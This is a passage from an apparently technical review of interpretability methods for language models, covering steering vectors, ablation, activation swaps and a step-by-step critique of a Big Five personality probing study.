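Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports the reverse case, in which a direction steers a model but cannot be decoded. Nadaf gave six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state after 15 incorrect demonstrations from the average after 15 correct ones. Adding the resulting "function vector" to the model's hidden states can make it do the task without demonstrations. In Gemma-2-9B, these vectors produced the correct past tense about 95% of the time.

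Nadaf then tried to decode the answers from the unsteered models with the logit lens. This method applies the model's output vectors to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if it came from the last layer, to see which words score highest. A task counted as decodable if the correct word was among the top ten in more than 10% of examples at some layer, and as steerable if steering was more than 10% accurate. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable but not decodable. Only 3 were decodable but not steerable, all in Mistral models.

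However, the method that failed was the logit lens, not a trained probe. The lens can find only information that a middle layer already stores in the format of the output, and models often convert information to that format late. In Nadaf's models, the lens usually found correct answers in layers 28 to 32, while the function vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8. A linear probe trained on those early layers might have succeeded where the lens failed.

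The lens is used to look for the answer, such as "Paris", whereas a function vector seems to carry the task, such as "name the capital". When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors themselves, it returned unrelated words even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. This is good evidence that a vector can steer without pointing towards the words it produces, and that the lens is a poor test of whether a vector will work. To show that a direction is controllable but not separable, a researcher would have to establish that a trained and properly validated probe cannot identify the model's task from the hidden states.

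## What successful steering leaves open

Steering with Gilg and colleagues' preference direction controlled Gemma's choices almost completely, yet ablating the direction changed hardly any of them. Successful steering therefore leaves open whether the model relies on a direction. It also leaves open whether other directions would have worked equally well, and whether the trait has one dimension or several.

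### Many vectors with the same effect

Adding a small vector αv to a hidden state changes the output by about αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each coordinate of the hidden state.

Suppose there are three coordinates and two outputs, and the rows of J are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Adding v = (2, 0, 0) raises the first output by 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding n = (−2, −2, 2) changes neither output, because its third entry cancels the first entry in one output and the second entry in the other. The vector v + n = (0, −2, 2) therefore has the same effect as v, even though the two are perpendicular. Adding any other multiple of n to v also gives the same effect, so infinitely many vectors steer this model identically.

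Ablation can distinguish these two vectors. The hidden state (3, 1, 0) gives outputs of 3 and 1. Ablating the direction of (2, 0, 0) changes the state to (0, 1, 0), and the first output falls to 0. Ablating the direction of (0, −2, 2) changes the state to (3, 0.5, 0.5), and the first output rises to 3.5.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove the general result that if a hidden state has d coordinates and J has rank r, the vectors that J maps to zero form a space of d − r dimensions. They put r at 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. That would leave 4,039 and 1,909 dimensions, most of the space in each model, where changes would not affect the later layers' output.

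In a real model, "ignore" is an approximation. Language models have more possible next words than coordinates, so J could have full rank, and then every direction would have some effect. A low rank comes from treating small effects as zero. J also differs between prompts, so a vector is equivalent to v only if the difference between them has a negligible effect on every prompt. The proof covers small pushes, but steering often uses large ones.

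The experiments add little to the proof. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness and humour from 50 pairs of prompts each. They steered Qwen and Llama with each vector, then with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, and scored the replies using word lists and features such as sentence length. Adding the random vector made almost no difference, with an average Cohen's d of 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

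However, steering with the perpendicular vector alone gave 96–101% of the trait vector's score. If the later layers ignored the perpendicular vector, it should have had no effect. More probably, neither vector changed the scores much. For formality, the reported differences imply scores of around 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, which leaves little room for an increase. The correlation between scores for the same prompt with and without the added vector was also only 0.02 to 0.41, although the researchers had predicted a high correlation.

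Extra assumptions can single out one of the equivalent vectors. In the three-coordinate example, a researcher who assumes that the true vector is sparse would choose (2, 0, 0), which has the fewest non-zero entries. One who wants the shortest vector would choose (4/3, −2/3, 2/3), which fits the steering results equally well.

Besides sparsity, Venkatesh and Kurapath list three conditions that could identify a vector:

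- The hidden state is a linear mixture of statistically independent traits whose distributions aren't normal.
- The trait's effect stays the same across several settings while its spurious correlations change.
- The trait's vectors at successive layers have a known relationship.

A full test of these conditions is left to future work. The second condition is the most practical for behavioural traits, since researchers can collect examples in which the usual confounds are not correlated with the trait.

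### When steering works, and for which prompts

The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* gives better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well. It compares mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, computed from seven kinds of training prompt that varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. But no kind of prompt was clearly best, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind were mostly easy to steer with the others. The vectors may still share a small component that produces most of the steering effect.

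Steering failed on many individual questions even though it worked on average. The thesis measured the gap between the model's scores for the answer with the trait and the answer without it. Vectors from every kind of training prompt widened this gap on average, but steering narrowed it on 29–43% of the test questions. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. At 50%, steering is no better than chance at widening the gap on a given question, so papers should report this share beside the mean effect.

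#### Agreement between training pairs

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well. One was directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector s and the differences Δᵢ. Each Δᵢ is the difference between the hidden states with and without the trait for one pair of training examples, and s is the average of these differences.

Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes s shorter. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as s. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, these ratios would mean average cosines with s of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Even the ratio for the least steerable behaviours indicates some common direction, because 500 unrelated differences would typically be about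 22 times as long as their average.

The other predictor was Cohen's d between the two groups' projections onto s. Behaviours with a higher d had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In the histograms, the groups were clearly separated for the most steerable behaviours and overlapped heavily for the least steerable.

The link with effect size is partly arithmetic. The thesis added s without rescaling it, so behaviours whose differences cancelled were also steered with a shorter vector. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is cleaner evidence, because shortening a vector shrinks an effect without reversing it.

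A histogram along the mean difference was also more useful than one along a fitted probe. The thesis fitted a discriminant and a logistic regression to 1,000 training activations and plotted those same activations. The discriminant separated the two groups even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, which is unsurprising because there were more coordinates than examples.

#### Choosing a layer or a behaviour

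Bhattarai and Alhanai checked whether their correlation of 0.76 between separation and steering only reflected differences between datasets or between layers. It was still 0.74 after they removed the average differences between datasets, and the same after they removed those between layers. Separation therefore helps predict both which layers will steer a given behaviour and which behaviours a given layer will steer. The rank correlations after the same two adjustments were 0.56 and 0.72, so separation is a weaker guide to the exact order of the layers.

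They also ran a simulation in which they knew the trait's true direction. The separation ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. A plausible explanation for the results in real models is that poorly separated examples give a poor estimate of the direction. But the simulation assumes that a true direction exists, so it can't explain what happens when a trait has none.

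These two studies are the best argument for plotting projections before steering. Heavy overlap along the mean difference is a good reason to expect weak or inconsistent steering. Clear separation is a less reliable sign that steering will work, since a confound can produce it. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, where steering can work much better than in free text.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs don't activate

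A direction may also steer by triggering a computation that the model never performs on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when a direction has two parts. One is a "disconnected" part, along which the hidden states vary without affecting later computation. The other is a "dormant" part, which hardly varies but would affect the output if it were changed.

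Suppose that a model encodes the user's anger along a disconnected direction, which doesn't affect its output, and that moving its hidden state along a second, dormant direction would make it apologise. A researcher finds a direction halfway between the two and copies the projection onto it from an angry conversation into a calm one. Because the copied difference has a component along each direction, it also moves the hidden state along the dormant one, and the model apologises. In an ordinary angry conversation, the user's anger doesn't change the activation along the dormant direction.

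Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how often interventions would use them. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt but could change the answer when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their natural range. In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she", and the researchers trained directions to produce the opposite answer. When the planted pathways were of the type that drove individual units outside their natural range, 81–100% of the successful interventions got more than half of their effect from them.

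Checking whether the edited hidden state looks natural doesn't solve the problem. On the same task, distance to the nearest natural hidden state identified successes that depended on a planted pathway with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. The edited states in those cases were, if anything, closer to natural ones than the states produced by edits that worked properly.

Checking the later layers was more effective. Liu and Chen limited each unit's activation there to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their normal range. It was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

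This problem was less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on one grammar task did, but only for directions constrained to avoid the main natural axes of variation. The danger is probably greatest for directions trained to have a large effect, since training can find these pathways.

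A test on one kind of prompt can also miss effects on another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a constructed example in which an edit changes nothing in some contexts but alters behaviour in others. It recommends testing even seemingly harmless interventions across contexts.

### What an ablation removes

Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a trait, but its result depends on what the edit removes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the intended property) and selectivity (how well it leaves other properties alone).

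The tests used BERT, which had to choose the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The edits targeted whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural. Separate validation probes then checked whether the edits had changed this information without changing the same information about the other noun ("keys").

Some edits switched singular to plural or the reverse, and their completeness is the probability the validation probe gives to the new value. Other edits tried to remove the information, so that the probe should give each value a probability of 0.5. With two possible values, completeness is then

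1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

where p is the probability of either value. A probe that is still 90% confident gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the probe's predictions about the other noun, scaled so that the largest possible change gives 0.

The table shows each method at its best setting in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
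| AlterRep | Linear, switches the value | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, switches the value | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP | Linear, removes the information | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Linear, removes the information | 0.30 | 0.78 |

INLP, the repeated-removal method that Elazar and colleagues used in their BERT experiments, had a completeness of only 0.33. After it was applied, the validation probe was still about 83% confident on average about whether the subject was singular or plural. AlterRep used the same kind of probes but pushed the hidden state to the other side of their decision boundaries. At most settings, this made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time, while the unedited model was right 98.6% of the time.

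An incomplete edit makes a trait look less important than it is, because the model can still use whatever survives. An unselective edit makes the trait look more important than it is, because removing other information also changes the model's behaviour. For example, if ablating a sycophancy direction also removes information about which claims are true, the model's replies will change even if the direction played no part in whether it flattered users. The partial loss of Chinese after Srivastav's ablation could reflect either problem.

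Low completeness may be partly due to the validation probes. Every English noun is either singular or plural, so removing information about number produces a hidden state unlike any the probes were trained on. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation and regard the mismatch as a basic problem with removal. It may matter less for traits that come in degrees, since a reply can be moderately sycophantic.

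AlterRep was the most reliable method in BERT's last three layers, but non-linear edits did better in the first nine. A linear ablation in a middle layer may therefore miss information that the model stores non-linearly. BERT is much smaller than current chat models and the task was grammatical, so the pattern may not hold for behavioural traits in larger models.

#### Two ways to find the direction to remove

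Whether an ablation works can also depend on how the researcher found the direction. One author's independent experiments compared mean differences with logistic-regression directions for refusal and sycophancy. Steering worked in every case reported, but ablation did not:

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the mean difference | Ablating the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
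| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The author's explanation is that a mean difference can consist mostly of a confound, such as sentence length or formality, that also varies a lot within each group. Ablating the mean difference then removes the confound but leaves most of the behaviour's cause. To test this, the author removed the largest within-group principal component from Gemma's hidden states and recomputed the mean difference. Ablating the new direction reduced refusals by 17 points.

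This is a good reason to try more than one direction before concluding that a model doesn't use a trait. But the experiments are small, and the author chose and tested the rule for picking between directions on the same data. The reported AUROCs also conflict, since the author claims at least 0.91 for every direction but lists 0.49 for Mistral's mean difference. An unselective ablation could also reduce refusals, so a successful ablation doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, though the author treats it as proof.

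### Stronger evidence of use

If a model uses a direction, prompts with higher projections onto it should produce the trait more often, even among prompts with the same topic, format and kind of user. A researcher can test this without changing the model by measuring the projection at the last token of each new prompt and then sampling several replies. Walsh and Barkett's direction for settled losses failed a test like this. Even if a direction passes, something else could cause both the projection and the behaviour.

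A swap between matched examples tests for a causal effect while keeping the size of the change natural. Take two prompts that differ only in whether they elicit the trait, with hidden states h₀ without it and h₁ with it. Copying only the projection onto a unit vector v gives

h₀ ← h₀ + (v · (h₁ − h₀))v

In the three-coordinate example, (1, 0, 0) and the direction of (0, −2, 2) steered the model identically, but the hidden states for two prompts can differ along only one of them. Suppose h₁ − h₀ is (2, 0, 0). Swapping the whole hidden state raises the first output by 2, and so does swapping only the projection onto (1, 0, 0). Swapping only the projection onto the direction of (0, −2, 2) has no effect, because both hidden states have the same projection there.

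A bigger effect from a swap isn't necessarily better. Copying the projection onto (0.92, 0, 0.38) raises the first output by 2.41, more than swapping the whole hidden state does, because it moves the third coordinate, on which the two prompts didn't differ. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the hidden state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. One part can therefore have a bigger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction.

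They found such excesses in real models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they trained a direction to reverse the model's verdict on a film review. At the last hidden state before the output, swapping the projection onto this direction had three times the effect of swapping the whole state. Training directions to match the effect of the whole swap, instead of making the new answer as likely as possible, removed most of the excess across their experiments. Papers should therefore report the effect of swapping the whole state as well as the effect of swapping the projection.

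A direction that matches the whole swap's effect on the trait isn't necessarily the one that encodes it. In the example, copying the projection onto (0.71, 0, 0.71) also raises the first output by 2, but it raises the second output by 1, while the whole swap leaves the second output unchanged. Measuring other behaviours as well as the trait can reveal such false matches. If a direction transfers much less of the trait than the whole swap does, the model may encode the rest along other directions.

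Removing the direction, with the ablation controls described earlier, should then mostly eliminate the trait on ordinary prompts. The model should still answer factual questions and write coherently.

If a swap transfers the trait but ablation doesn't reduce it, the model probably has another copy of the information or another way to produce the behaviour. If steering works but a swap between well-matched prompts does nothing, the direction may still be useful for controlling the model, but the difference between those prompts must affect its behaviour through something other than that direction.

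## A published personality study checked step by step

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) looked for directions in Llama 3.3 70B for the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). They conclude that the directions are effective probes, but steering with them works reliably only in forced-choice questions. They cover nearly every step from data to steering, and report their disappointing results as openly as their good ones.

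### Where the trait scores came from

Llama answered a 50-item questionnaire in the role of each of 406 characters from 38 fictional worlds. Each trait had ten items, and each answer was a rating on a five-point scale with a short explanation. Llama strongly agreed with "I feel little concern for others" as Logan Roy, the media tycoon in *Succession*, and disagreed as the mob boss Tony Soprano. Scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and reversing the negative items gives Roy 16 for agreeableness and Soprano 27, on a scale from 10 to 50.

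Frising and Balcells compared the scores with 300,000 human responses to the questionnaire and found that the scores fell within the human range. This makes them plausible as scores for people in general, but doesn't show that Roy's score is accurate for Roy. The characters came from an online quiz that also provides volunteers' ratings of them, so a direct comparison was possible, but the study doesn't report one. Without it, we can't rule out that the scores partly reflect how likeable Llama makes each character seem.

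Frising and Balcells collected hidden states by putting the explanations into the system prompt, telling Llama to respond consistently with them, and giving it ten ordinary instructions, such as naming the primary colours. At every layer, they took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt, and the average over the reply.

The explanations are a problem because Llama wrote them to justify the ratings that make up the score. Roy, for example, explains his answer about concern for others by saying that he puts his own interests first. The prompt therefore contains the label in words, and a direction could predict agreeableness by tracking how agreeable the description sounds. Averaging over the reply avoids reading the description directly, but the reply still follows the description.

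The explanations can also reveal who the character is. Frising and Balcells showed ChatGPT-5 the descriptions of Soprano and of Lady Mary Crawley from *Downton Abbey*, and its first guess was right both times. A direction might therefore partly reflect which fictional world a character comes from, since Lady Mary's explanations are full of "poise" and "upbringing" and Roy's are about business. Fitting the directions on characters from some worlds and predicting the scores of characters from others would test this, but the study reports no test on held-out characters.

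### Forty-one points in 8,192 dimensions

Frising and Balcells grouped the characters by their score on a trait, averaged the hidden states in each group, and used least squares to fit

s = w · a + b

where s is a score, a is the average hidden state for that score, and w is the trait's direction. Ten five-point items allow only 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 points, while Llama's hidden states have 8,192 coordinates. As in the earlier coin-toss example, least squares can then fit almost any scores perfectly, including shuffled ones. A good fit to these points would be no evidence of a personality direction.

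The study sensibly averaged characters with the same score because this made the regression more stable and gave the same directions across prompts. But if the regression weights all scores equally, as the formula implies, one character with an extreme score counts as much as the average of 30 characters in the middle, so a few unusual characters could largely determine the direction. As with the averaged roles behind the Assistant Axis, the fit also can't show how well the direction would predict a single character's score.

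*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* includes a test on new characters, described earlier. The quoted lines in that test contain almost no explicit trait words, and none of 10,000 random permutations of the traits matched the observed agreement with human ratings. Frising and Balcells's results don't show whether their directions would do better or worse.

### Five nearly perpendicular directions

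For comparison, Frising and Balcells also used singular value decomposition (SVD), which, like PCA, finds directions of high variance without using labels. At layer 18, the regression directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular. The three ways of reading the hidden states gave reasonably aligned regression directions for the same trait. The leading SVD directions were almost perpendicular to the regression directions at the last token. They interpret their results as suggesting that the direction of highest variance contains no information that correlates with the traits.

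This doesn't follow, as the earlier two-coordinate example of flattery and warmth shows. The discriminant there was (1, −0.9). With equal groups, the direction of greatest variance is about (0.75, 0.66), which is 83 degrees from the discriminant but still separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.65. Projecting the characters onto the SVD directions and correlating the results with their trait scores would have answered the question.

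The low cosines between traits are also weak evidence that the traits are independent, because random directions have low cosines too, and probes with very different weights can give similar scores. The correlation between the five scores on new characters would be more informative. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), however, reports substantial geometric dependence between steering vectors for the Big Five in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B.

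Frising and Balcells did not test whether steering one trait changes the others, which is what matters for control. *PERSONA* (2026) tested one pair of traits and found that steering towards "nervous" also moved "careless", by 18% as much as it moved "nervous".

### The adjective test

The best evidence for the directions comes from a test using adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. Frising and Balcells told Llama to answer in a way that fit an adjective, then projected the hidden state at the last token onto the trait's direction. They plotted the projections and an ROC curve for each layer. An ROC curve shows the trade-off between hits and false alarms at every cut-off, and the area under it is the AUROC. The projections for high-end and low-end adjectives separated cleanly for all five traits, most clearly in the middle to late layers.

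The regression never used these adjectives, so overfitting can't explain the separation, and showing every layer avoids reporting only the best one. But the text gives neither AUROCs nor effect sizes, so a reader can't compare the result with a baseline. A later paper, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), describes the directions as effective probes but weaker steering vectors, although only the steering result was quantified.

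Three explanations other than personality remain open:

- **Shared meaning.** The questionnaire includes "I don't talk a lot" and "I am quiet around strangers", which mean much the same as adjectives like "quiet". The direction may simply register what the prompt's words mean. A text-embedding model trained on the same character descriptions would show how much of the separation the words alone can produce.
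- **Desirability.** Most adjectives for high agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability are compliments. The low cosines count somewhat against one shared direction for compliments, but projecting each trait's adjectives onto all five directions would be a better test.
- **Chance.** Adjectives probably differ along a few strong axes, so even a meaningless direction might separate them well. Shuffling the scores among the characters, refitting and testing on the same adjectives would show how often this happens.

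### Steering, and how the study scored it

Frising and Balcells steered by adding α times the direction to the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer. They found that replies stayed coherent for α between −0.4 and 0.4. For the main test, they gave Llama five extraverted and five introverted statements and had it choose the five that best fitted its persona. The score was the share of chosen statements that were extraverted.

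With the direction from the prompt averages, Llama's choices moved steadily from one extreme to the other as α changed. The direction from the reply averages was less reliable. The last-token direction never reversed the preference completely, and the shares levelled off at about 0.6 and 0.4. The adjective test, which provides the published probing evidence, used the last-token direction rather than the prompt-average direction that steered best, though the two are related.

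The ten statements also overlap with the training data. Frising and Balcells say that five came from the original questionnaire, but their own list of its items contains six, including four of the five introverted statements. Reporting results for the four new statements separately would show whether the effect extends beyond wording in the training data.

The study reports no random-direction control. The SVD vectors are a partial substitute, since their lack of a systematic effect shows that not every vector can change these choices. But they may be unusually easy to beat, because Quemy found that steering GPT-2 along high-variance directions affected its output less than steering along random ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) ran both random and shuffled-label controls on OLMo-3 models. Its sycophancy vector raised the judged score to 42.5, while the controls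 lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases, so zero effect would have been the wrong baseline.

All the published forced-choice results are for extraversion. Frising and Balcells also describe reliable shifts in ratings on questionnaire items but don't show those results. The evidence for control therefore covers one of the five traits.

Steering stopped working when the system prompt included a character description. The character was an extravert, so there was little room to make the answers more extraverted, but pushing towards introversion didn't change them either. This shows that an explicit description can override the vector at the strengths tested. The test is worth repeating with an introverted character.

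For open-ended replies, Frising and Balcells judged the effect by reading the outputs. They published replies to one prompt, about a difficult decision, at five steering strengths. At −0.5 the narrator calms an angry friend, and at +0.25 the narrator loves telling the story and worries about leaving a boyfriend. One reply at each strength can't show whether steering caused such differences. Frising and Balcells acknowledge that personality may show only subtly in such scenarios and that human scoring remains the best standard. Their finding of "limited influence in open-ended generation" therefore means they saw no clear effect in the replies but didn't measure its size.

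### A trait, or answers about a trait?

The forced-choice test is a questionnaire in another format. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes in such answers carry over to behaviour by using the same steering vectors on both. It tests four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two questionnaires and two gambling tasks, in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon.

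The study built vectors from descriptions of risk-takers, from Big Five profiles, from instructions for the tasks, and from the models' own choices. An effect counted if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test passed.

| Source of the vector | Questionnaires | Gambling tasks |
|---|---|---|
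| Trait descriptions (risk or Big Five) | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Task instructions | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Vectors from the models' own choices passed in all 16 gambling combinations but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. They weren't general risk-taking vectors, because only 7% of their effect carried over to the other gambling task. The vectors from task instructions seemed to affect both gambling and questionnaire answers, but only 32% of their effect on gambling remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed surface cues, mainly cues about choosing larger quantities. The study covers one trait and tests single decisions rather than long tasks, but it is still a strong reason not to infer behaviour from steered questionnaire answers, especially when the vectors are built from trait descriptions, as Frising and Balcells's were.

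The same gap appears without steering vectors. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), prompting models to adopt an agreeable persona clearly raised their self-reported agreeableness but did not consistently change their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that 25 models' agreement with statements about themselves was a poor predictor of their choices in scenarios built from those statements.

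There is also good evidence that steering personality can work in open-ended text. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, added mean-difference vectors to every token of the reply and increased their strength until the text lost fluency. On a scale where no steering gives 6 and perfect control in both directions gives 10, steering Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.1 and a strong prompting method scored 8.7. Steering beat prompting in 11 of 14 models.

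Blas and colleagues also found that a vector's effect depended on the source of the activations. They computed one mean-difference vector from "Yes" and "No" answers to questions about a trait, and another from first-person statements expressing it. On the questionnaire, the vector from answers had the strongest effect of the six methods in 28.6% of comparisons, and the vector from statements in 47.3%. In open-ended replies, the figures were 1.2% and 89.5%. These percentages count only how often each vector ranked first, so a vector that rarely did may still have had some effect. But a vector that does well on trait questions can be a poor choice for free text.

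Frising and Balcells's weak open-ended results may come from their steering method, which used regression weights instead of a mean difference and, by their description, changed only the last prompt token. Blas and colleagues found that steering every token of the reply worked better than steering every second one. *The Steerable Self* compared methods in small Llama models. Mean-difference vectors raised judged trait expression by about 25%, but probe vectors had no reliable effect.

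But the open-ended replies in Blas and colleagues' tests began with "I would", so the models were only describing what they would do. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, came closer to testing behaviour. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model with sparse-autoencoder features for each Big Five trait and report changes in its advice across varied situations and in its performance on social tasks. They had also checked that the features still distinguished high-trait from low-trait reactions after paraphrasing, though the difference for neuroticism fell from 274 to 151 out of 500 pairs. The changes in performance could have causes other than personality, but the steering results make it unlikely that personality steering affects only questionnaire answers.

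Frising and Balcells controlled only Llama's choice among statements about extraversion. A better vector might well have changed its open-ended answers too. To show control of the trait, they would need to measure behaviour that doesn't involve self-description, such as how often Llama starts small talk or asks the user a personal question.

### The strongest supportable sentences

| Claim | What the study supports | Common overstatement |
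|---|---|---|
| Separable | "Directions fitted to described characters separate high-trait from low-trait adjectives in Llama 3.3 70B." | "Llama's own personality is linearly encoded." |
| Trait-specific | "The directions transfer from character descriptions to adjectives, and those for different traits have low cosines." | "Llama has five independent personality axes." |
| Controllable | "Without a character description in the prompt, adding the extraversion direction changes which statements about extraversion Llama picks." | "The Big Five can be turned up and down." |
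| Used | "The study did not test whether Llama's ordinary behaviour depends on these directions." | "These directions produce Llama's personality." |

The adjective test is unusual because it goes straight to a new kind of example, which is harder than testing on more characters. Testing on held-out characters and reporting an AUROC or a correlation would still make the first sentence much more precise.

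### Matching results to claims

Yap recommends that studies report intervention results beside every probe score. The table below applies the same principle to the other common kinds of result.

| Result reported | Claim it can support | Check it needs first | Wording to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters in a principal-component plot | None alone; a reason to test whether the trait is separable | Colour the points by source, topic and length | "The groups differ along a main axis of variation in these examples." |
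| High probe accuracy or AUROC | Separable | Hold out whole characters or questions; shuffle labels and repeat every choice; run a text baseline | "A linear score at this layer distinguishes the groups in new examples from this dataset." |
| Large Cohen's d | Separable | Find the direction on other examples; plot single replies | "Scores for single new replies differ by this many standard deviations." |
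| Success on a new kind of example | Trait-specific | Vary the trait and likely confounds separately; score related traits | "The score follows the trait across these settings." |
| Low cosines between trait directions | None alone | Correlate the scores; steer each trait and measure the others | "The directions have different weights." |
| Steering changes answers to trait questions | Controllable, for those answers only | Use new questions, both signs and random directions | "Adding the direction changes the model's answers about the trait." |
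| Steering changes conduct in other tasks | Controllable | Measure coherence and side effects; score replies blind | "Adding the direction changes this behaviour in these tasks." |
| Steering has no effect | None alone | Try other doses, tokens and vectors; include a trait that does steer | "This vector did not change the behaviour at these doses." |
| Ablation reduces the trait | Used | Compare with equally large removals; check other abilities | "On these prompts, the behaviour depends partly on this direction." |
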